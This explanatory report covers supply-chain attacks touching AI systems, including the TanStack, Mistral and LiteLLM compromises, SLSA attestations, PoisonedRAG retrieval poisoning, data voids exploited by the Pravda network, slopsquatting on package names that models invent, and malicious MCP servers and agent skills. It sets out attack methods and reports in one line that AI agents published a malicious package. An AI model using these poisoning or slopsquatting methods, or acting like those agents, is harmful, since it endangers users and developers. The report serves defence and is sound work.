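The workflow's tests detected a problem, and both runs that published malicious packages failed, but by then the packages were already on npm.

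Attackers had used a poisoned cache before, against Ultralytics in 2024. Trusted publishing limited what TanStack's attackers could steal, since the token was short-lived and they had to use it while the job was running. But a few minutes inside the job were enough to publish malicious packages, which could then steal longer-lived credentials from the people who installed them.

### Mistral's libraries

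The attack, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, spread as a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. It reached more than 170 packages, including libraries from the French AI company Mistral that developers use to call its models.

Mistral (2026) traces its part of the attack to one developer's device and says its wider infrastructure was unaffected. It does not explain how the worm got from that device to the registries, but stolen publishing credentials are the likely route. Nine malicious versions appeared on npm and one on PyPI, and they were available for about three hours on each registry.

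The npm versions were harmless by accident, because they referred to a file that did not exist. The PyPI version, 2.4.6 of the mistralai library, worked on Linux. When a program imported the library, it downloaded a second program that ran in the background and collected credentials. Mistral warns that removing the version from the registry does not remove it from lock files, private mirrors or stored container images.

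Even a company that sent all its questions to Mistral's models through LiteLLM would have avoided the malicious code, because LiteLLM contacts Mistral's service directly over the web and does not use the mistralai library. If the railway company's gateway needs only one or two simple functions from a library, the company could write them itself, which would remove that library and everything it installs from the list of parts that can fail.

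### Two devices at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days after the attack, reports that the malicious code affected two employees' devices and reached some of the internal source code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI confirmed that the attackers took a limited number of credentials from these repositories, but no other code or information.

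OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data, production systems or intellectual property, and says that customers' passwords and API keys were unaffected. It also checked its published software for unauthorised changes. These are the company's own findings, although it hired an outside firm to help investigate. It reported finding no evidence only two days into the investigation, and that is a weaker claim than its statement about the repositories, which it says it confirmed.

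The affected repositories held the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps. Someone with a copy could sign a fake ChatGPT app so that it appeared to come from OpenAI. OpenAI found no such app, but replaced the certificates as a precaution and asked Mac users to update their apps by 12 June.

The old Mac certificate stayed valid until then because cancelling it at once could have blocked genuine apps when people first opened them. In the meantime, OpenAI arranged for Apple's separate approval step, notarization, to reject any new app signed with the old certificate. Macs block apps without this approval by default, though users can override the block. A project that publishes only a signature has no second check and would face a harder choice between breaking genuine copies and leaving a stolen key usable.

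After an earlier attack, OpenAI had begun to set a waiting period on its package installers. The waiting period would have stopped the two devices from downloading the malicious package, but they had not yet received the new settings. OpenAI is among the richest users of open-source software, yet it had not finished introducing a setting that the railway company could turn on in an afternoon.

### Were these "Level 3" packages?

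TanStack's malicious packages came with attestations that, according to SLSA, had valid signatures but did not meet Build Level 3. Several news reports had described them as "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations", which would mean that a high level of the standard had failed to prevent the kind of tampering it exists to prevent.

At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and users can verify who signed the record. npm's attestations meet this level. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and from its own secrets:

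- One build must not be able to plant files in a cache that another build uses.
- A build must not be able to reach the service's secrets, such as the key that signs attestations.
- A build must not be able to leave anything behind that influences a later one.

The SLSA project says the TanStack attack broke all three rules, and that the build service therefore can't have met Level 3. The project has a reputation to protect, but its argument is easy to check against the facts of the attack. A cache did carry code from one run to another, and code inside the job did obtain the signing token.

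SLSA also claims that a Level 3 builder would have blocked this route. This is true almost by definition, since a builder that allows cache poisoning is not at Level 3. It is less clear how easily a project can get such a builder. To get one on GitHub, developers currently have to run the build in a shared workflow that they did not write. Fewer people can then interfere with the build, but everyone who uses the workflow has to trust whoever controls it.

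The news reports' mistake is understandable because the level applies to the builder, and a valid signature alone does not show which level the builder reached. A user who checked only for a valid signature would have accepted the malicious packages, whatever level the reports assigned them.

### What an attestation proves

Suppose the railway downloads a package with an attestation that names a repository, a workflow and a build service. The railway's installer checks the signature and finds that the hash matches.

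| Question | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Has the file changed since the signing? | No | No |
| Who signed the record? | Someone or something with the identity of a job from that workflow, possibly an intruder inside the job | The build service, with a key that the job could not reach |
| Could another build have interfered? | Possibly | No, if the service meets the standard |
| Did the maintainers intend to release this code? | Unknown | Unknown |
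| Is the code harmless, and are its dependencies? | Unknown | Unknown |

The last two rows matter most to the railway, and a higher level does not improve them. If Jia Tan had released XZ Utils through a perfect Level 3 builder, the attestation would have accurately recorded that the builder made the package from Jia Tan's files.

An attestation therefore becomes useful when someone compares it with what they expected. The railway could require a particular repository, workflow and builder for each library, and reject anything else. TanStack's malicious packages would have passed this test too, because their repository, workflow and builder were all correct and only the code running inside the job was wrong.

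SLSA suggests asking for more kinds of signed evidence, such as a record of who reviewed each change, the results of a scan for known flaws, or a machine-readable list of a product's components, called a software bill of materials (SBOM). Few organisations could check all this for hundreds of libraries, so SLSA proposes a summary attestation, in which a trusted organisation checks the evidence and signs a single verdict. The railway could manage to check for that signed verdict, but it would then depend on the organisation's judgement as it now depends on the maintainers'.

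### LiteLLM's forgotten key

The October attack on LiteLLM began with an accident on 27 May. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explain that a settings file in a public repository contained the master key to LiteLLM Agent Platform, the company's experimental tool for running coding agents. The team quickly noticed and overwrote the file. Strangers might already have copied the exposed keys, so the team also listed them for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

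On 10 October, more than four months later, an attacker used it to enter the platform. The platform's agents needed a GitHub token to propose changes to code. A token restricted to that task would have limited the damage, but LiteLLM had given the platform a token that belonged to an owner of its GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's permissions. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before making sensitive changes, but not when someone uses a token of this type.

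The attacker then added workflows to LiteLLM's internal repositories that sent out every secret they could read, including two engineers' tokens. In other internal systems, the attacker looked mainly for keys to AI providers' services.

To publish a malicious version, the attacker had to change the repository that controls LiteLLM's releases. The first attempt failed because very few people could approve changes there. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pointed the pipeline at "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of "BerriAI/litellm". The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. The table follows the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), with the time of LiteLLM's discovery from Jensen and Wang.

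| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the restrictions and redirects the pipeline |
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes container images of the same version |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting the records of these runs |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
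| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines it |
| 14:20 | The last malicious container images are gone |

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports LiteLLM's first theory, that the attacker had found the tokens in the logs of an internal gateway exposed to the internet. Jensen and Wang's later account replaces that theory. According to Ankura (2026), nobody has established a link between the October attack and the one in March.

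### What the October release did

Version 1.107.0 stole credentials much as one of the March versions had, by adding files that run whenever Python starts. It looked for cloud and browser logins, the login files of coding agents such as Codex and Claude, and the provider keys in the gateway's database. Help Net Security reports that about four and a half hours after the first thefts, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials gave access to. The attacker probably wanted to run expensive models on the victims' accounts.

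All of this is machine compromise. As in March, the malicious version also included a program that could fetch more code, but the file that would direct it was empty when researchers at the security company Socket checked.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* gives Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads from PyPI. Socket puts LiteLLM's normal rate at about 23 million downloads a week, or 2,282 a minute. PyPI's method from March then gives the share of installations that took the newest version:

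(49,000 / 104 minutes) / 2,282 ≈ 471 / 2,282 ≈ 21%

The share in March was about 46%. Both attacks happened on a weekday around midday in Europe, so the drop may mean that more users had started to pin versions or wait before updating. It may also reflect the different download counts used in the two estimates.

In August the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. This count is a better guide to the number of victims than was available before.

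### Why the hardening after March was not enough

LiteLLM had rebuilt its pipeline in the spring, and IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists most of the safeguards that were in place by October.

| Safeguard | What happened in October |
|---|---|
| Security scans run separately from releases | The attacker did not come through a scanner |
| A separate release repository with few approvers | It stopped the attacker's first attempt, but not the owner's token |
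| Trusted publishing | The upload came from the genuine pipeline, so PyPI accepted it |
| Signed container images | The pipeline signed the malicious image |
| Version labels on images that nobody can move | Older versions stayed clean, but general labels such as "latest" led to the malicious image |
| Approval from an account locked to one device in the office | LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week |

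Most of these safeguards were responses to the March attack, and they worked well enough that the October attacker had to use the pipeline itself. But they all depended on keeping attackers from acting as an owner of the GitHub organisation, because an owner can change the rules.

LiteLLM relaxed the approval rule so that it could release repairs more often. For those few days any two engineers could start and approve a release. Two-person approval protects against one dishonest or careless engineer, but it does little against a thief who holds two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that anyone with the owner's token could have removed the original rule anyway. They believe the attacker used several identities because that would look more normal in the logs.

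The stricter rule would still have forced the attacker to make another conspicuous change. That change would probably have gone unnoticed, since nobody is known to have reacted to the others before the release.

### What LiteLLM changed

LiteLLM first locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure was safe. It then began revoking every token for every internal system and outside supplier, including ones the attacker probably never saw. This takes a lot of work, but the attack had come from a single key that the company missed in a list of exposed keys.

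On 23 October, LiteLLM replaced the key that signs its container images. In November it stopped storing such a key and moved to keyless signing, in which the pipeline proves its identity with a short-lived token each time it signs. This removes another secret that a thief could copy, but it would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker never needed to copy the signing key. Such tokens can also be stolen, as happened at TanStack, where intruders took one from a running job.

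The company also announced a private registry. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, argue that attackers with AI agents can quickly turn a published fix into an attack on users who have not yet installed it. LiteLLM will therefore give some organisations fixes for the most severe flaws before publishing them.

This addresses accidental flaws but would not prevent another hijacked release. It also leaves everyone outside the private registry exposed for longer, and if anyone inside it leaks a fix, attackers could learn of the flaw before the public has the fix. LiteLLM says it will still publish every fix eventually.

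Customers who used a separate private release of LiteLLM escaped the October attack. This is modest evidence for keeping a second release path, because the attacker may not have tried to reach that release.

### Isolated builders and checks on the source

Neither SLSA nor LiteLLM reports a trial, so the case for each remedy rests mostly on reasoning about what it would have done in these attacks. An isolated builder would have blocked the route through TanStack's cache. TanStack's original mistake would have remained, because SLSA does not grade whether a project lets strangers' code run with too much authority. That code could still have stolen any other credentials it could reach. TanStack has since removed the risky setting and added automatic checks of its workflows.

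Isolating the builder would not have protected LiteLLM, because the attacker told the pipeline to build from the wrong repository and an isolated builder would have followed the same instruction. Checking the source could have helped. The build records for the container image listed the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", and a program comparing this name with the expected one would have caught the extra hyphen, which a tired engineer could easily miss. But an attacker who expected the check could have used the owner's token to put the malicious code in the genuine repository instead.

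The newest version of the SLSA standard is meant to cover that case with records of how each change entered the source code, including whether review rules were active at the time. A user who required these records would reject a change that went in while the rules were off. The attacker would then need to get malicious code past a real review, or use stolen accounts to fake one.

### Approval from a physical device

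If every release needs approval from a specific physical device, such as a laptop in an office, a thief who copies a token remotely can't publish a release with the token alone. An owner's token could still be used to change the approval rule, so a project would also have to require the device for any change to that rule. It would have to keep requiring the device in busy weeks, when people are most tempted to make exceptions.

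The approver must also know what they are approving. At TanStack, the next release job would load the poisoned cache, whoever started it. A maintainer with the right device could have set off the attack by approving an ordinary release. Approval would have helped only if it came after the build, when someone could inspect the finished package, and if npm itself had enforced it. Conditions in the workflow would not have been enough, because the attackers' code bypassed them by publishing directly to npm.

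### Alerts

Both of TanStack's malicious runs ended in failure, so SLSA argues that an alert for any failed run that publishes something would have revealed the attack within minutes. The alert would take little effort to set up and would rarely go off by mistake, because a failed run should not normally publish anything. An attacker who knows about the alert can try to avoid it by letting the run finish successfully.

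At LiteLLM, an alert on changes to the release rules would have been more useful. The attacker finished changing them 31 minutes before the malicious version appeared on PyPI, which might have been long enough to stop the release. The two workflow runs that stole the engineers' tokens were a warning sign 11 days earlier, but the attacker deleted them within minutes, so alerts have to go somewhere the attacker can't delete them.

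Someone also has to be available to respond. The malicious release came out at 4:40 in the morning in California, and LiteLLM's staff learned of it more than 45 minutes after Upwind's researcher had reported it. The container images stayed up for almost an hour longer than the PyPI version because the company had to wake the people who could remove them. A small project with one volunteer may have nobody who can respond at that hour. Its registry could hold back any release that follows a change in the release rules until a maintainer confirms it, though this would delay some legitimate releases.

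### Independent rebuilding

A rebuilder takes a project's public source code, builds the package again on separate machines and publishes the result or compares it with the official one. TanStack's poisoned cache would not have affected the rebuilt package. The benefit is even clearer for LiteLLM, because IT-Administrator reports that the official source code for version 1.107.0 did not contain the malicious code. A rebuilt package would have lacked the files that ran whenever Python started, and comparing it with the official package would have revealed them.

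Comparing a rebuilt package with the published one works best when the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces an identical file. Many builds are not reproducible, often for harmless reasons such as a date stored in the package. The rebuilder then has to judge which differences matter, or users have to install the rebuilt copy and trust the rebuilder instead of the original pipeline. Rebuilding also takes time, so it protects only users who wait for the result.

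It matters where the rebuilder gets the source. Debian built XZ Utils on its own machines, but from an archive that Jia Tan had prepared, so its build included the backdoor. If the maintainers' public source code or a dependency contains malicious code, every honest rebuilder will reproduce it.

The equivalent for a model's weights would be to retrain the model from the same data. This is far too expensive for a large model, and most makers do not publish the data. A rebuilder could still repeat later steps that need less computation, such as converting a pickle file to safetensors, and check that the numbers came out the same. That would have caught a conversion service that altered models, but not a backdoor already in the original weights.

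## What deployed systems fetch for themselves: pages, tools and packages

An independent rebuild can check a part that someone chose before launch, but a deployed AI system keeps taking in new ones. The railway company's assistant calls outside tools and reads web pages while a passenger waits. The company's programmers use a coding agent that picks and installs libraries. A program makes most of these choices, often without anyone checking them.

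### How a fetched page decides an answer

Retrieval has two steps. A program called a retriever turns the question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. It has already done the same for every text in the collection. It then scores each text T against the question Q:

score(Q, T) = sim(f(Q), g(T))

Here f and g compute the embeddings, and sim measures how closely two lists agree. In the second step, the model receives the question along with the k highest-scoring texts and writes an answer based on them.

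None of this changes the model's weights. A planted page can affect answers as soon as the retriever finds it, and its effect normally ends when someone removes it. Poisoned training data takes months to reach users and is much harder to undo. The attacker can also test a planted page the same day by asking the assistant a question.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, point out that a planted text works only if the retriever ranks it among the top k results and the model gives the attacker's answer after reading it. They therefore built each text from the target question, copied word for word to make the text closely match the query, and a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that supported the false answer.

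They chose 100 factual questions from each of three public collections and added five planted texts per question. The table gives the results for PaLM 2, a Google model. The last column gives the results when they left the question out of the planted texts.

| Collection | Texts in it | Correct answers without the attack | False answers with the attack | False answers without the added question |
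|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 70% | 97% | 69% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 80% | 99% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 83% | 91% | 57% |

The size of the collection gave almost no protection, because the planted texts had to outrank only the few others on the same subject. Seven other models gave similar results. Zou and colleagues also tried rewording the questions and filtering out improbable text, and found both defences insufficient. Like Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents, the planted texts read as ordinary writing, and they contain no instructions to the model.

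The test favoured the attacker. The researchers planted five texts per question and the retriever passed five to the model, so for Natural Questions about 4.8 of the five texts it read were planted, and almost nothing contradicted the false answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows the attacker only one text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks. But Zou and colleagues put their texts straight into the collection, whereas on the open web an attacker first has to get a page past a search engine, which may consider a site's reputation as well as its wording. The models they tested also date from 2023 or earlier.

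The results apply most directly to a company's own collection. If the railway lets partner firms upload notices that its assistant can search, the dishonest ticket broker needs only a few notices and a good guess at what passengers will ask.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-studied case on the open web is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. One of the network's English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard concludes that the network is aimed at search engines and AI systems instead of human readers.

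NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published seven months later in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, reported a much lower figure.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
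| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13: five from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five modelled on obscure Pravda stories |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8% |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard tested each claim with three prompts: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 151 repeated a false claim. But 150 of the 450 were responses to the third kind of prompt, so the headline figure doesn't measure how often an honest user would be misled. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious.

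Users who asked in good faith also got false answers. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and four treated a staged video as real when NewsGuard asked about it neutrally. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told DW that neutral and leading questions also produced false claims. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), an appendix by Alyukov and colleagues, shows that no chatbot linked to a Pravda site when asked whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, instead of why.

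Their own sample is smaller than it looks, because they asked each chatbot the same 13 questions eight times. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, while almost all the links to Pravda sites came from Microsoft's Copilot. Only four of those 21 answers used a Pravda link as support. In the other 17, the chatbot may have relied on a different site or on its training, or made something up.

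Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, subjects on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 14 were to NewsGuard's questions, 20 were to the questions modelled on obscure stories, and none were to questions about the three widely debunked claims. The researchers argue that if the network had successfully "groomed" the models, links would have appeared across all kinds of question.

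This is good evidence about where planted pages work, but little evidence about whether anyone planted them on purpose. Reliable outlets don't cover an invented event until the story has spread, so whoever invents one also creates the void. Lawfare describes disinformation exploiting voids in this way, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial. The broker could do the same on a small scale. No newspaper has written about who sells tickets at one obscure station, so his page may be the only one that answers the question.

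Neither audit shows whether the articles entered any model's training data. A chatbot that links to an article has probably just fetched it.

### Tests in 2026

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a larger test, based on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned organisation founded by the Wagner mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, 16.6% of the answers repeated or supported the claims in a way that could help spread them. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without saying that the information came from a sanctioned source, and 52% rejected the claims.

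One of the five models was GPT-4.1 Mini. OpenAI replied that it had retired this model, which had been available only to developers and never in ChatGPT. Another was Mistral Small 3.2, also a small model, so the results may not match what people see in the main chatbots.

GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) tested newer models on subjects that the researchers had first shown to lack mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. Including contested claims is a looser standard than counting only false ones, but two unrelated models did almost equally badly, which fits the idea that the missing coverage matters more than the model.

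The German broadcaster NDR found much less. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that chatbots cited the Pravda network in 2 of NDR's 30 queries, although the network's German site had published over 800,000 articles in three years.

The share of answers that repeat a dubious claim ranges from 5% to 71%, and the choice of questions seems to matter more than the year. These tests do not measure how often users ask about such obscure subjects. Only the chatbot companies could count that, and Alyukov and colleagues ask them to publish aggregated usage data.

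### Package names that models invent

Coding models sometimes tell a programmer to install a package that does not exist. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and others had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), the roughly 40,000 programming questions used as prompts came partly from Stack Overflow and partly from language models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In total, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

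Many of the invented names recur. Spracklen's team took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. Of the names, 43% came back every time and 39% never did. Fewer names recurred across models, with 81% appearing in only one model's output.

An attacker can exploit an invented package name only if it recurs, because only then can the attacker predict that future users will be told to install it. To find such names, the attacker can put many ordinary programming questions to a model and note which invented names keep appearing, then register one on PyPI or npm with malicious code inside. Neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. Once the name is registered, the install command runs the attacker's code instead of reporting that no such package exists, an error that would have alerted the programmer to the mistake.

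This is called slopsquatting. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the word to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. Unlike the torchtriton attacker, a slopsquatter does not need to know which libraries a company uses.

### Invented names on 2026 models

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five newer models Spracklen's questions in April 2026 and checked the package names they gave against the live registries in November.

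| Model | Invented share of all packages named | Python answers with an invented name | JavaScript answers with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.15% | 0.69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.11% | 0.60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.88% | 1.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 4.68% | 0.81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 3.85% | 0.59% |

DeepSeek's weights are open, and its rate is now similar to the others'. GPT-5.4-mini's share of affected answers is low partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

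It is doubtful that commercial models have improved since 2024. The first versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, but they counted some correct code as wrong because a Python library's name inside a program can differ from its name on PyPI. For example, programs import the package pillow as "PIL". Correcting this and other errors cut every model's rate by about a fifth. Spracklen's team extracted names in much the same way, so the 2024 figures may contain similar errors, and Churilov's uncorrected rates are arguably the fairer comparison with the 2024 average of 5.2%.

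All five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 of them for Python. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of models from four AI companies. Just over half are one character away from a real package's name. Others may come from tutorials that use an informal name for a library, which would explain why unrelated models make the same mistake.

Churilov did not test coding agents that can look up a name before using it. Such agents may do better, provided the lookup does more than confirm that the name exists.

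### Who registers the names

By November, someone had registered 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 names the models had invented. One of the new packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, which may belong to attackers, researchers reserving the names, or people who just liked them.

That single package is the closest thing to confirmed abuse in the study, but it does not show that the attacker chose the name because models invent it, or that anyone installed it on a model's advice. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Attackers and models may sometimes arrive at the same plausible name independently.

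A list of the package names that all the models invented was public by mistake for six months, which let Churilov test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. During that time, someone registered 1 of the 104 names on the list, compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones. The comparison would have detected only a very large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

Out of 10,000 Python answers, roughly 400 to 600 contain an invented package name. If 1% of those names get registered within six months, and attackers don't favour the most common ones, about four to six of the answers would name a registered package. Most of the registered packages are not known to be malicious. An attacker who hijacks a popular library such as LiteLLM reaches far more people, but slopsquatting requires no break-in. Churilov puts the cost of a comparable search for names at about $1,160, and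 registering them is free.

### Library versions that models choose

A model can name a real package and still pick a bad version. Wang and colleagues found that 37% to 56% of tasks included a version with a known flaw when they asked ten models to put a version number in a comment beside each library. When they asked the same models for a separate requirements file, the usual way to list dependencies, the models left out most of the version numbers, and the researchers assumed that an installer would take the newest release.

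| Model | Libraries given a version: file | Libraries given a version: comments | Tasks with a known flaw: file | Tasks with a known flaw: comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 95% | 28% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% | 88% | 34% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 91% | 31% | 51% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46% | 72% | 36% | 56% |
| Qwen3-30B | 59% | 27% | 44% | 37% |

In the GPT-5.4 row, the requirements files left almost every library at the newest release, yet 28% of tasks still included a known flaw. When the model chose nearly all the versions itself, the share rose to 46%. The model's choices seem to account for roughly 18 of those 46 percentage points, though the two sets of answers did not use exactly the same libraries. The shares are high overall partly because Wang and colleagues selected only libraries with at least one recorded flaw.

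The versions that models choose are bad mainly because they are old. The most popular ones came out 9 to 31 months before each model's training data ended. Between 72% and 91% of the flaws were public by the time the data ended, so the models could have encountered the warnings in training. But comparatively few pages mention the flaws, while the old versions appear in years of tutorials and answers. The paper's example is version 41.0.3 of the library cryptography, which installs without warning and has seven known flaws. Of the flawed versions that models put in comments, 63% to 75% had at least one flaw rated high or critical.

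Old versions also often fail to run. With versions in comments, only 20% to 63% of the tasks installed and passed an automatic check of the code. This offers some accidental protection, since a programmer has to replace a version that won't install.

Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but supplying the version from outside reduced the flaws substantially. The railway should therefore let a tool with access to current security notices choose versions. Leaving the version blank is a poor substitute because it exposes the railway to malicious new releases.

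### Tool servers

An agent often connects to external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. A tool server is a program that offers one or more tools, such as "send an email" or "look up a booking". When the agent starts, the server sends it the name and description of each tool. The model reads these descriptions, and to use a tool, it writes a request. The agent's software passes the request to the server, which carries it out and returns a result for the model to read.

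A malicious server can compromise a machine because it runs code and usually holds a credential for the service it connects to. It can also change the model's later output or actions by putting false or manipulative text in the descriptions and results the model reads. Some servers run on the user's own computer, where pinning the version keeps the code the same. Others run on the operator's machines, where the operator can change the code at any time without the user installing anything.

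The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service that had nothing to do with the package. The package's publisher had copied Postmark's public code and released 15 versions that worked normally. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled. Koi Security discovered the change about a week later.

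An agent using the package wrote the same emails as before, and recipients still received them, so testing the model would not have revealed the problem. The attacker didn't need to steal a password, because users had already given the tool permission to send email. A three-day waiting period would probably have expired before anyone noticed. If the railway had used the package to send refund confirmations, the publisher would have received passengers' names and booking details.

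### Add-ons for agents

Agents also use skills, which are folders of written instructions that may include scripts. A skill for refunds might explain the railway's rules and tell the agent which tool to call. Because the agent follows the instructions, they can be as dangerous as a program, but a scanner that looks for malicious code may miss them because they are written in ordinary sentences.

In February 2026 Koi Security reported that it had checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a public collection for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and found 341 (12%) to be malicious. The instructions for most of these led the user to install a supposedly required program that stole passwords. The fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face used the same trick, but an agent with enough permissions might carry out the instructions itself. The share of malicious entries was far higher than in any scan of model files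 that counted only confirmed malware, probably because the collection was new, growing quickly and open to almost anyone.

Agents can also carry out such attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had published a malicious package.

### Choosing which pages to trust

A search system can rank established sites above unknown ones, which should work well on subjects that established sites cover. In a data void, there may be no better page to rank first, so the planted page still reaches the model. The system would also need a minimum standard for sources, and the assistant would have to tell users when it found no reliable source. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines should detect data voids and pass a warning to the chatbot.

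GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites to exclude. NewsGuard doubts that blocking is enough, because the Pravda network keeps adding domains and the claims it republishes are also available at their original sources. An assistant that blocks every Pravda domain could still read the network's claims on Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily cited Pravda sites as sources.

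The railway's assistant is easier to protect than a general chatbot because its searches can be limited to the company's own pages. That would keep the broker out as long as he can't add to those pages. Passengers would lose answers about the ferry that meets the train unless staff also approved the ferry company's site.

### Checking packages

The simplest defence against invented names is to check that a package exists in the registry before installing it. This catches only unregistered names, so it fails once an attacker registers one. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that half of the wrong names their detector flagged already existed on PyPI, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. One was "pil", which a model might suggest to someone who needs pillow. They added a second check, based on a package's name and PyPI record, which caught the lookalikes.

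*PackMonitor* instead checks each package name while the model is writing it. Spracklen and others have also proposed retraining models to stop inventing names, using the registry to label each name as real or false. Churilov notes a weakness that they acknowledge. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the name will be labelled as real, and the training could reinforce it.

An allow-list is stricter. The company lists the packages its agents may install, and the installer refuses everything else, including an invented name that someone has registered. Someone must review each addition, and programmers in a hurry will be tempted to approve whatever the agent requests. Approving a package by name also doesn't vet its future releases. LiteLLM would have been on many such lists in March, so a company still needs lock files and a waiting period.

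### Restricting what an agent can do

Permissions limit the damage when the other checks fail. The railway can run its coding agent, like the PDF reader, on an isolated machine without upload tokens or provider keys. It can let the customer assistant issue refunds only to the card used to buy the ticket, and require a person's approval above a certain amount. Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce these rules, because a planted page could make the model ignore a rule that exists only in its instructions.

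Restrictions work less well when an attack needs only the permissions the tool needs for its normal job, such as sending email. Even if the railway had allowed postmark-mcp to contact only Postmark, the hidden copies would have gone out, because Postmark itself delivered them. A rule at the email service that allowed one recipient per confirmation would have blocked them, and regular checks of the service's delivery records could have revealed the extra address.

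## What carries over from supply-chain security in other software

Most of these defences come from ordinary software security, where people have used them for longer and against real attackers. Two cases shaped much of current practice. In 2020 intruders altered an update to a widely used network program while its maker, SolarWinds, was building it. In 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a free library, forced organisations around the world to search their systems for copies they did not know they had.

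### SolarWinds: a backdoor in a signed update

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies use to monitor their networks. According to Krebs on Security (2021), SolarWinds sent customers an update in October 2019 that contained test code the intruders had modified. By February 2020 the intruders had a program called Sunspot on the machines that built Orion. When the build opened certain source files, Sunspot swapped in altered copies just before compilation, the step that turns source code into a working program. Reading the stored source code alone would not have revealed the change. SolarWinds signed the resulting program and sent it out as an ordinary update.

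PortSwigger's *SolarWinds' CISO on the legacy and lessons of Sunburst* reports that 18,000 customers were exposed, including Microsoft, NASA and the US justice and state departments. The White House said in February 2021 that the intruders had used the backdoor to compromise only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

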